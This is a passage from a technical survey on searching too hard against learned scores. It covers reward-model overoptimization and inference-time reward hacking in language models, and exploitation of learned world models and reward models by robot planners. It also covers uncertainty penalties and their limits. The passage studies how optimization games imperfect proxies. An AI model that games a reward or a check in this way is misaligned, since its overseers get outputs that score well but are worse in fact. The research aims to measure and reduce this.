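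*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes taking more steps, which refines each candidate, from running more restarts, which provides more candidates to choose from. Selecting the lowest-energy result from $N$ restarts is *best-of-N* sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of $N$ answers, with negative energy as the score. The analysis of noisy scores and rare mistakes therefore applies directly, and extra restarts can be harmful when a few wrong answers have very low energies.

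Energy-Based Transformers have an advantage over latent distance because they run the descent during training as well as in use, so the energy function learns on the kind of candidates it will later score. Singh's step-counting network had not been trained on imagined states when it was first applied to them. Training on the descent's candidates helps less when the descent runs much longer than it did in training, or when many restarts produce unusual candidates.

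The evidence on longer descents is encouraging but limited. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes IRED, an earlier energy-based method that begins with a smooth energy landscape, moves to sharper ones and takes more steps on harder problems. The extra steps helped it solve harder Sudoku puzzles and plan paths through larger graphs than those in its training data. *An iterative energy-based multimodal transformer for joint retrieval of wheat soil moisture* (2026) describes a much smaller model that estimates soil moisture, leaf area and plant height from satellite data. Eight steps gave both the lowest final energy and the best average accuracy, whereas exploitation would make the energy keep falling while the accuracy got worse. This result is only weak evidence about language models because it comes from one small regression model.

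Using the energy as a verifier has a further weakness, because the same function produces the answer and checks it. A learned energy may be low for some wrong Sudoku grid, and then the descent can lead to that grid and the final comparison will prefer it. A program that checks grids against the rules rejects every wrong one, however long the search runs.

Puzzles with known solutions make it possible to test whether the search or the learned energy caused an error. Let $y^*$ be the correct answer and $\hat y$ the wrong one that the model returned. If $E_\theta(x, y^*) < E_\theta(x, \hat y)$, the energy ranks the two correctly and the search stopped too early or got stuck, so more computation may help. If the inequality is reversed, more computation only makes the wrong answer more likely. Repeating the comparison with longer descents and more restarts would distinguish a poor energy from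 an exploitable one. With a poor energy, wrong answers would have lower energy than the correct one even in short searches, while with an exploitable energy the share of such answers would grow with more search.

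## How far does reward-model overoptimization in language models match this?

Researchers have measured the effect of searching too hard against a learned score most thoroughly in language models. The score there comes from a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person sees two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual assumption, named after Bradley and Terry, links these choices to the scores $r$:

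$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that its answers score higher under the reward model, whereas *best-of-n sampling* keeps the weights fixed and searches at run time. The language model writes $n$ answers independently, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This is like a single round of CEM with one elite and no refitting, so the selection argument about noisy scores and rare mistakes applies directly.

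### The original scaling laws

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of an optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, in place of human judgement. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, then trained *proxy* reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

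They measured the amount of optimization by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized language model and the original. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on $n$ and equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With the gold score of the original model set to 0, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

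The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Setting the derivative of the gold score to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with height $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, it is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with height $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The last column below uses invented coefficients, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, to show the shape of the best-of-n curve.

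| $n$ | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these numbers, the gold score peaks near $n = 147$ and returns to 0 only at about 24 million answers. Best-of-n overoptimizes slowly because $d$ grows slowly with $n$. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still predicted the gold scores well when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$.

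One of their prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of -0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

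The coefficients change smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the size of the reward model. Larger reward models have a smaller $\beta$, so the decline is gentler. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fits every size. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount.

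Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between $\alpha$ and the slope of the proxy score to regressional Goodhart, and they attribute $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart. Independent normal noise alone could not produce a decline, as the noisy-score example showed. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, because it treats the gold model's scores as the truth.

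### The 2026 revision

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model the possible answers have independent, normally distributed gold scores with standard deviation $\sigma$. A method that has seen $M$ comparisons and may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the original model can then gain at most

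$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from $K$ is proportional to $d$, which matches the straight initial rise of the best-of-n curve. The limit from $M$ exists because the comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the data contain no information about any others. It grows very slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$.

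To test the data limit, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each amount of data $M$, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. The curve $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted these peaks with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99, while growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, with $R^2$ values of 0.992 and 0.990, so the data were not enough to tell which was right. With noise that flipped a third of the labels, the $R^2$ of the $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit dropped to between 0.947 and 0.963.

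This supports the older result about the initial rise and adds a rule for how far to optimize. The KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. For best-of-n, that means $n$ can grow as a power of $M$, but the gap between the upper and lower bounds leaves the rate anywhere from about $\sqrt M$ to $M$. The rule gives a growth rate but not a value of $n$, because nobody knows $p$.

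The formula levels off and never falls because it describes the best possible use of the data. If a proxy equalled the expected gold score given the comparisons, optimizing it harder would never lower the average gold score. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from trained reward models falling short of that ideal, and the theory does not describe how they do so. Aouad and colleagues have not tested their law with human labels or with reinforcement learning.

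### Can a safe n be chosen in advance?

The decline also appears when answers are checked for correctness instead of scored by another model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, ran best-of-n with a small language model on school maths problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at $n = 512$. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. An uncertainty penalty, the kind of remedy the next section covers, removed most of the fall on the maths problems.

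Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, look for the $n$ at which the decline begins, which they call the *hacking threshold*. They replace each answer's proxy score by its percentile $u$ among the language model's answers. If $r(u)$ is the true reward at percentile $u$, the average true reward of the best of $n$ answers is

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n\, u^{n-1}\, du$$

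At the threshold the derivative is zero, which gives the condition $\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$. The HedgeTune algorithm solves this for $n$ using a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score. In the earlier rare-mistake example, the best $n$ is about 13.

Their theorem that $f$ either moves in one direction or turns exactly once for any bounded true reward is too general. Suppose an answer is right exactly when its percentile is between 0.8 and 0.9 or above 0.999. Best-of-n then returns a right answer with probability $0.9^n - 0.8^n + 1 - 0.999^n$, which rises from 10% at $n = 1$ to 28% at $n = 7$, falls to 5% at $n = 45$ and rises again to 63% at $n = 1{,}000$. The theorem does hold if $r(u)$ turns at most once, as when the reward model overrates only its top-scoring answers. Otherwise a threshold found at small $n$ may be only a local peak.

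Khalaf and colleagues also test *soft best-of-n*, which draws one of the $n$ answers at random with weights that rise exponentially with the proxy score. MPPI uses the same weights but averages the candidates instead of drawing one. In a test where the proxy was wrong only about its top 5% of answers, a well-chosen temperature improved the true reward by 10% over ordinary best-of-n once $n$ reached about 50.

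HedgeTune needs a sample of true rewards, and its threshold applies to an average over prompts. The direct equivalent in planning is to stop CEM at a round chosen on separate problems, as Tian and colleagues did. This also requires known outcomes, and it uses the same stopping point for every problem.

### Search against step-by-step verifiers

A reward model can also score unfinished answers. A *process reward model* rates each step of a solution, and *beam search* uses the ratings to decide which partial solutions to continue. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the search holds $K$ partial solutions, keeps the $b$ with the highest scores and extends each of them in $K/b$ ways. This is closer to CEM than best-of-n is, because each round generates new candidates from the highest-scoring ones in the previous round.

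Searching over partial solutions also gives scoring errors more chances to cause harm. Overrating a dead end wastes computation, and underrating a good start may lead the search to discard it permanently. If a search has a 95% chance of keeping at least one solvable partial solution at each step, it has only a 36% chance of still having one after 20 steps.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse search that keeps a single partial solution. Such a search fails as soon as one dead end outscores every solvable alternative. They show that this becomes more likely as the reasoning gets longer, assuming the scoring errors contain independent normal noise. They cite experiments by Cinquin and colleagues (2025) in which tree search guided by a process reward model did worse than plain best-of-n, and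 the gap widened with depth. Joo and Klabjan's own method keeps partial solutions that score well and differ from one another. It improved guided search by 17–35% on average and beat the alternatives in 14 of 16 settings.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives an example in which beam search fails even though the value function has no estimation error. That function scores a partial solution by averaging over the ways the language model might finish it, so a start with one excellent but unlikely ending can score lower than a start with many mediocre ones. In the terms used earlier for planners, the cost function is poor rather than exploitable.

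### A planner with a reward model

Like best-of-n, planners with a learned cost combine a learned proxy with a search that selects for high scores. With some planners, true performance also rises and then falls with more search, as it did for CEM with DINO-WM on Wall but not on PointMaze or Push-T.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, test the analogy by giving an MPPI planner a reward model trained on preferences. They start from a policy that copies recorded behaviour, the counterpart of the original language model. At every control step, the planner adds noise to this policy's intended actions to get 256 candidate sequences, scores them with the reward model and executes the first action of their weighted average. In the main experiments, the candidates run in the true simulator, so all modelling error comes from the reward model. Lowering the temperature $\lambda$ from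 3 to 0.01 takes the search from gentle to hard.

| Task | Comparisons | True return, gentle search | True return, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,000, crowd workers | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper | 2,000, crowd workers | 468 | 356 |
| Opening a drawer | 500, synthetic | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer | 2,000, synthetic | 899 | 948 |
| Sliding a plate | 500, synthetic | 950 | 436 |
| Sliding a plate | 2,000, synthetic | 977 | 319 |

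On HalfCheetah, the copied policy alone scored 412, so hard search did worse than no search. When the true reward replaced the learned one, hard search improved the return from 884 to 980, so the reward model caused the loss. Hopper is weaker evidence, because the return fell even with the true reward (575 to 396). Quadrupling the number of labels made search safe on the drawer but not on the plate.

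One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of drawer clips without knowing the true scores. Excluding undecided pairs, the choices agreed with the true ranking 97.6% of the time. With a reward model trained on these human labels, the gentlest search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but at every temperature of 0.1 or below the drawer stayed shut in all 20.

When Bakshi and Bose plotted the true return against $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ between the planner's weights and its candidates, the results for each task fell near one curve. That is the axis Gao and colleagues used. For small $d$, the expected gain from drawing a plan according to the weights is

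$$\sqrt{2}\;\rho\,\sigma_J\, d$$

where $\sigma_J$ is the spread of the true returns among the candidates and $\rho$ is the correlation between learned and true returns. So $\rho$ and $\sigma_J$ together play the part of $\alpha$. As the temperature drops, the expected true return keeps rising exactly as long as learned and true returns are positively correlated among the plans that carry the weight. It starts to fall when that correlation turns negative. A correlation near zero, like the one Wang and colleagues found among the CEM elites on Push-T, would roughly mean that more search gains nothing.

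The tasks are small simulations with 10 to 20 runs per setting, but the experiment controls for nearly everything except the reward model. It shows that the language-model result can carry over to a planner. Four differences could still change how often this happens or how severe it is.

### Moving away from a reference

Best-of-$n$ can make any answer at most $n$ times as likely as it was. With $n = 100$, an answer the language model gives once in a million tries appears at most once in 10,000. CEM and gradient-based planning have no such limit. For example, CEM might plan 50 action variables, starting each with a standard deviation of 1 and ending with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a mean one unit from where it started. The KL divergence from the starting distribution is then about 115, and best-of-$n$ would need around $10^{50}$ samples to reach the same divergence.

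The search also starts from a different place. A reward model is usually trained on answers from the language model it will later score, but CEM's first random actions may look nothing like the recordings used to train the world model. In that case, staying near those first actions doesn't protect against the world model's errors.

This predicts that planners can go wrong faster than best-of-n, and that a search anchored to the policy in the data should be safer. The evidence is mixed. The gradient-based planner of Agrawal and colleagues exploited DINO-WM on PointMaze while CEM did not, which suggests that the search method matters. But Bakshi and Bose anchored their search to a copied policy, and it still failed. They also tested best-of-n over single robot actions, using a scorer trained on 500 synthetic comparisons, and it did worse than one noisy action once $n$ reached 16.

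Apparently nobody has compared best-of-n, CEM and gradient-based planning on the same task and the same scale. KL divergence may not be the right scale for that comparison. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, but that the two methods look similar when plotted against the proxy score. For planners, the natural equivalent of the proxy score would be the predicted cost.

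### Errors that build up

A reward model usually scores a finished answer once, but a planner's predictions feed into one another, so its errors can grow with the horizon. For longer plans, the true score should therefore peak at a lower value and with less search. Cinquin's result about depth fits this prediction for language models. *Search or Scoring?* also fits it, reporting that scoring failures became more common on Push-T when the goal was farther away. None of these experiments varied both horizon and search strength in one planner, which would be needed to see whether the peak moves.

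Losses also add up over decisions. Bakshi and Bose prove that, in a deterministic world, the difference in episode return between the planner and the copied policy is a sum with one set of terms per step. A small loss at each of 200 steps can therefore ruin an episode even though no single choice looks bad.

### Observing and replanning

A robot can look at the result of an action and plan again, so it might recover from a plan that exploits an error. Replanning should help most when the dynamics model is wrong, because a new observation replaces the mistaken prediction. It should help less when the reward model is wrong, because a model that overrates plans that leave the drawer shut will probably overrate them again at the next step. Bakshi and Bose's planner replanned after every action and still lost up to 76% of the true return.

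Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested wrong forecasts. Their robot policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, proposes up to 75 short action sequences, and a simulator scores each for progress and safety. The robot executes the best one for five steps and then chooses again. To create errors, they made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly, or added noise of 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. The results cover 60 cases with ten runs each:

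| Scoring simulator | Candidates | Task completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Noisy positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |

With wrong dynamics, the search kept at least two-thirds of the gain in safe completion but less than half of the reduction in violations. Replanning may explain this, since a robot can retry a missed grasp but can't undo a collision with someone's hand. The differences in completion are small enough to be due to chance, but the gap in violations between the accurate simulator and the over-responsive arm is too large for that.

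Some declines don't show up in the averages. On the hardest tasks involving human hands, with the over-responsive arm, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out this group after seeing the results, but the fall reappeared when they ran more repetitions. Under position noise, the number of choices that the simulator predicted to be safe but that violated a constraint rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A filter that uses the simulator's predictions can't catch these.

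Neither experiment ran the same planner with and without replanning. Repeating Tian and colleagues' round-by-round test with replanning would show how much of the adversarial rate remains.

### A wrong forecast or a wrong judgement

A reward model approximates human judgement, which is slow to collect and sometimes unclear. A world model approximates the next observation, which a robot can record by itself. One human comparison carries at most one bit of information, whereas one recorded step gives a vector of numbers to learn from. The logarithmic law of Aouad and colleagues therefore need not hold for world models, and exploited errors in the dynamics should be easier to find and correct. Nobody seems to have measured how a planner's peak success grows with the amount of world-model training data.

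Attempts to correct the errors have had mixed results. Fixing the position labels removed most of the exploitation on Wall, but retraining on the planner's own action sequences did not shrink the gap between predicted and true cost on PointMaze.

Held-out accuracy may also be a weaker guide to robustness under optimization for world models than for reward models. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of data. For LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, a fivefold lower validation loss did not lower the adversarial rate. Accuracy can also fail to predict robustness for reward models. Bakshi and Bose's reward models predicted 75–97% of held-out comparisons correctly, but harder search made the robots perform worse.

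A planner with a learned critic can have both kinds of error at once. Bakshi and Bose report that hard search still lowered the true return when they replaced the simulator with a learned dynamics model.

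## How well do uncertainty penalties and conservative planning work?

A hard search makes planning worse when it finds plans whose cost the model badly underestimates. An *uncertainty penalty* adds cost wherever the model's predictions look unreliable, so the search is less likely to choose such plans. *Conservative planning* keeps the search close to the actions and states in the training data, so it is less likely to find such plans at all. Most tests of both remedies use simulated robots, and the results range from large gains to large losses.

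### How an ensemble measures uncertainty

The usual way to estimate where a model is unreliable is to train an *ensemble*. Engineers train several networks $f_1, \dots, f_K$ on the same recordings, starting each from different random weights. Where there are plenty of data, all the networks have to fit them and end up making similar predictions. Where there are few data, nothing forces the networks to agree, and their predictions spread out. One measure of the spread is the average squared distance from the ensemble's mean prediction $\bar f$:

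$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\|f_k(s,a) - \bar f(s,a)\big\|^2$$

If five networks predict that a push will move a block by 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1 centimetres, $u$ is 0.004. If they predict 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 centimetres, the mean is the same but $u$ is 8.

The planner then minimizes the predicted cost plus a weight $\beta$ times the uncertainty it accumulates along the plan:

$$\min_a \; \hat J(a) + \beta \sum_t u(\hat s_t, a_t)$$

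In reinforcement learning, where higher is better, the same idea replaces each reward $r(s,a)$ by $r(s,a) - \beta\,u(s,a)$.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. Networks trained on thousands of coin flips agree that heads has a probability of one half, so their disagreement is low even though the next flip is unpredictable. A penalty meant to keep the planner from exploiting model errors should target epistemic uncertainty, because the model may be wrong where it lacks data.

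Most JEPA world models have neither measure, because they use a single network that returns a single prediction. A planner could sample several futures from a probabilistic version such as *VJEPA*, and their spread would show the predicted variability of the outcome. The spread would not necessarily show where the network lacks data, because a single network can predict a narrow distribution around the wrong outcome.

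### What a penalty can guarantee

A good enough uncertainty estimate would solve the problem of hard search. Suppose that $u(a)$ is at least as large as the model's error $|\hat J(a) - J(a)|$ for every plan, and that the planner picks the plan $\hat a$ with the lowest $\hat J(a) + u(a)$. For any other plan $a$,

$$J(\hat a) \;\le\; \hat J(\hat a) + u(\hat a) \;\le\; \hat J(a) + u(a) \;\le\; J(a) + 2u(a)$$

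The first and last steps use the condition on $u$, and the middle step holds because $\hat a$ has the lowest penalized cost. If $a$ is the best available plan $a^*$, the regret is at most $2u(a^*)$. This bound depends only on the uncertainty about the best plan, and searching harder does no harm. Without the penalty, the bound was twice the largest error on any plan the search could reach, so one large error could ruin the choice.

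Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proved a guarantee of this kind for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from fixed recordings and can't try out actions to correct its model. Their method trains a policy inside a learned model with penalized rewards. If $\eta(\pi)$ is the true return of a policy $\pi$, and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted uncertainty that the policy accumulates when it runs in the model, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

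$$\eta(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \max_\pi \big[\, \eta(\pi) - 2\beta\,\epsilon_u(\pi) \,\big]$$

The model learned from the behaviour of the policy that produced the recordings, so that policy should have a small $\epsilon_u$. The trained policy should therefore do about as well as that policy or better.

The theorem requires an *admissible* error estimate, meaning that $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action. Nobody can check this condition in regions without data, where the penalty is needed most.

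The theory also sets the penalty's weight, which can be impractically large. If rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, one version of the theorem prescribes $\beta = \gamma/(1-\gamma) = 99$. This version measures model error by the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. An error of 0.01 at one step then nearly cancels the largest reward that step could bring. A deterministic world model puts all its probability on one predicted state, so it gets the maximum penalty unless its prediction is exactly right. Another version uses the ordinary distance between predicted and real states, which suits deterministic models better, but it requires a limit on how quickly the true value changes across states, which Yu and colleagues say is generally impossible to verify.

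In practice, MOPO tunes the penalty weight and replaces the admissible estimate with a heuristic. Each network in the ensemble predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and $u$ is the largest of these standard deviations. It reflects both randomness in the world and lack of data, and the paper acknowledges that it has no theoretical guarantee.

### Do the penalties help in practice?

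Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 datasets recorded from simulated robots that run or hop. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. The comparison methods include one that copies the recorded behaviour and one that trains a policy in a learned model without a penalty.

| Recordings | Copying the data | Model, no penalty | Model with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
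| Average of all 12 sets | 25.1 | 23.5 | 36.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert data | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 |
| Hopper, medium and expert data | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 |

The penalty improved the average result on 11 of the 12 sets. The exception is Hopper with a mixture of medium and expert data, where copying the recordings gave an expert-level score of 111.9 and MOPO scored only 23.7. Given the guarantee, we would expect a score close to that of the recorded behaviour. The heuristic estimate may have missed large errors there, or the training may not have found the best policy for the penalized rewards.

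*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard boundary instead of a gradual penalty. It trains four networks and computes the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the state and action count as unknown, and the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step. A gradual penalty can let a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, but in *MOReL* the rollout cannot return after a single step past the threshold.

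Their guarantee depends on how soon the best policy would enter unknown territory. If it first does so after $T$ steps, the expected shortfall is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

plus terms for the remaining model error, imperfect policy optimization and limited data. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $\gamma^T$ is 0.90 for $T = 10$ and 0.007 for $T = 500$. The recordings therefore have to include most of what the best policy does in its early steps.

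Without pessimism, the real returns of policies trained in the learned model rose at first, but could fall quickly after a few hundred training steps. Planners show the same rise and fall as they search longer. With HALT, real returns rose almost steadily, and the return predicted by the pessimistic model never greatly exceeded the real one. Kidambi and colleagues report that MOReL had the best average return on 12 of 20 combinations of robot and recordings, but on HalfCheetah it scored slightly below the best earlier method on all five sets of recordings.

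Engineers who use a cost instead of a reward have to be careful about how a rollout ends. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also stops rollouts in unknown territory, but gives zero reward from then on instead of a large negative one. This discourages the agent from entering unknown territory when ordinary steps bring positive rewards. The effect would be reversed for a planner that adds up the positive costs of all predicted states, because ending the rollout early would lower the total cost.

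### A driving policy with an uncertainty cost

LeCun worked on this problem before he proposed his architecture. In *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (2019), Henaff, Canziani and LeCun trained a world model on 5,596 car trajectories from 45 minutes of video, recorded by cameras above a motorway. The model uses recent states and the driver's acceleration and steering to predict a picture of the area around a car, along with the car's position and speed. The cost rises when the car gets close to other cars or overlaps the lane markings.

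They obtained several predictions from one network by *dropout*, which switches off a random set of the network's units. Each set acts like a different member of an ensemble. The uncertainty cost is the variance of the resulting predictions, summed over all the predicted numbers. They then trained a policy by following the gradients of both costs back through the model over many steps. The policy drives without any search at run time, so this is not strictly a planner, but its training optimizes against the model's predictions much as gradient-based planning does.

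| Policy | Predicted driving cost | Uncertainty cost | Average distance | Reached the end of the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without uncertainty cost | 0.05 | 1,081.2 | 14.9 m | 0% |
| Trained with uncertainty cost | 0.13 | 0.4 | 168.8 m | 73.5% |

The policy trained without the uncertainty cost had less than half the predicted cost of the policy trained with it, but it crashed or left the road every time. A car that kept its speed and direction did better, reaching the end in 16.2% of the tests. The recorded human drivers covered 209.4 metres on average.

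The comparison is unusually clean because the penalty is the only difference between the two deterministic versions. The experiment is unrealistic in that the other cars follow their recorded paths and don't react to the controlled car. Henaff and colleagues think this probably makes the task harder, because the other cars never try to avoid a collision.

### Penalties in latent world models

PLDM, a latent world model that Sobal, LeCun and colleagues published in 2025, also uses an ensemble. Arnez and Gomez-Villa describe it in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) as having an ensemble disagreement cost, which would steer a cost-minimizing planner away from plans on which the predictors differ.

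Tian and colleagues ran the most direct test of an uncertainty penalty on a planner that searches at run time. On Wall, they retrained four predictors for DINO-WM and combined them with the released one. They ran CEM with a penalty on the disagreement among the five, scaled to match the spread of predicted costs across the candidates. Success after a full search rose from 0.39 to 0.61.

This is a large gain, but only about half of what the same world model gained from fine-tuning on corrected position labels, which brought it to 0.82. The ensemble did only slightly better than stopping the search early, which gave 0.56, and on 148 problems chance could explain that gap. It also needs more computation, because every prediction has to run through five networks instead of one. A search with 9,000 candidates and five prediction steps takes 225,000 predictions per plan instead of 45,000. The ensemble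 test covers only Wall, so it doesn't show whether a disagreement penalty would help on Cube or Reacher, where the errors have other causes.

### Errors that all members share

An ensemble can only reveal errors that differ between its members. Write each network's prediction as the truth plus an error $b$ that all the networks share and an error $e_k$ of its own:

$$f_k = f_{\text{true}} + b + e_k \quad\Rightarrow\quad f_k - \bar f = e_k - \bar e$$

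The error that the networks share cancels out of $u$. Networks share errors when they learn from the same faulty data, use the same architecture, or rely on the same pretrained encoder. The mislabelled positions behind the failures on Wall cause a shared error, because every predictor trained on those data should have learned the wrong rate. The penalty probably helped anyway because a long search moves toward unusual action sequences, where the networks also differ in other ways.

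The planner makes this weakness worse because it minimizes the penalty along with the predicted cost. Among the plans that the model overrates, the search therefore favors those on which the networks agree. Carlini and Wagner set a discouraging precedent in image classification in 2017, when they evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial images by optimizing the images against both the classifier and the detector. A planner with an uncertainty penalty runs this kind of combined optimization every time it plans.

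The rare-mistake example illustrates how much an imperfect penalty can help. One candidate in 100 was a mistake with a predicted score of 5 and a true score of -2. Suppose an ensemble detects nine in ten of these mistakes and leaves all other scores unchanged, so one candidate in 1,000 is an undetected mistake. With 300 candidates, the expected true score of the winner rises from -1.76 to about 1.6. With 3,000 candidates, it falls to about -1.7. The penalty allows a search ten times as large before the same damage appears, but doesn't prevent it.

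However, with an uncertainty penalty, a bad plan wins only if the model underestimates its cost and the uncertainty estimate misses that error. Such plans may be rare or hard to find. The driving experiment supports this view. Gradient descent directly minimized the dropout uncertainty estimate, lowering it to 0.4, and the resulting policy still drove well. But a policy network has to work across all the training situations, while a run-time planner can search for a plan that exploits both errors in the one situation it faces.

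Experiments on reward models have given mixed results. An ensemble of reward models can score an answer conservatively by using the lowest rating from any member, or the average rating minus a penalty for disagreement. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a gold reward model in place of human judgement, as Gao and colleagues had. Conservative scoring practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning it reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty.

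In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that their ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members sometimes made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalized better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training. Latent world models usually use the less diverse kind of ensemble. The five predictors on Wall, for example, shared a DINOv2 encoder, so they all lacked any information that the encoder discarded.

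### When a planner should seek uncertainty

An agent sometimes has to go where its predictions are uncertain. If a robot must reach a fridge outside the camera's view, the plans with the most certain outcomes may be those that never turn toward it. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards uncertainty instead of penalizing it. Its network generates several possible futures for each action sequence from different random inputs, and CEM minimizes the distance of these futures to the goal *minus* $\beta$ times their variance.

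They tested this in simulated kitchens and grouped 39 episodes by how much of the goal the robot could see at the start:

| Part of the goal visible at the start | Successes without bonus | Successes with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 50–80% | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 80–95% | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| At least 95% | 21 of 22 | 19 of 22 |

The bonus helped when the goal was mostly hidden but not when it was clearly visible. The groups are small, and the loss of two successes in the last row could easily be due to chance.

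The bonus may be less of a reversal than it seems, because the rest of the objective already contains a penalty. For $N$ predicted futures $\hat z^{(i)}$ with mean $\bar z$, the average squared distance to the goal splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|\hat z^{(i)} - z_g\|^2 = \|\bar z - z_g\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|\hat z^{(i)} - \bar z\|^2$$

The second part is the spread of the futures, so a planner that minimizes the average distance already avoids variable outcomes. With 10 futures and both terms averaged over the latent dimensions, the total weight on the variance is about $0.9 - \beta$. Feng and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$ in the kitchens, which would leave most of this penalty in place. Unless their code scales the terms differently, the bonus makes the planner avoid uncertainty less strongly but doesn't make it seek uncertainty.

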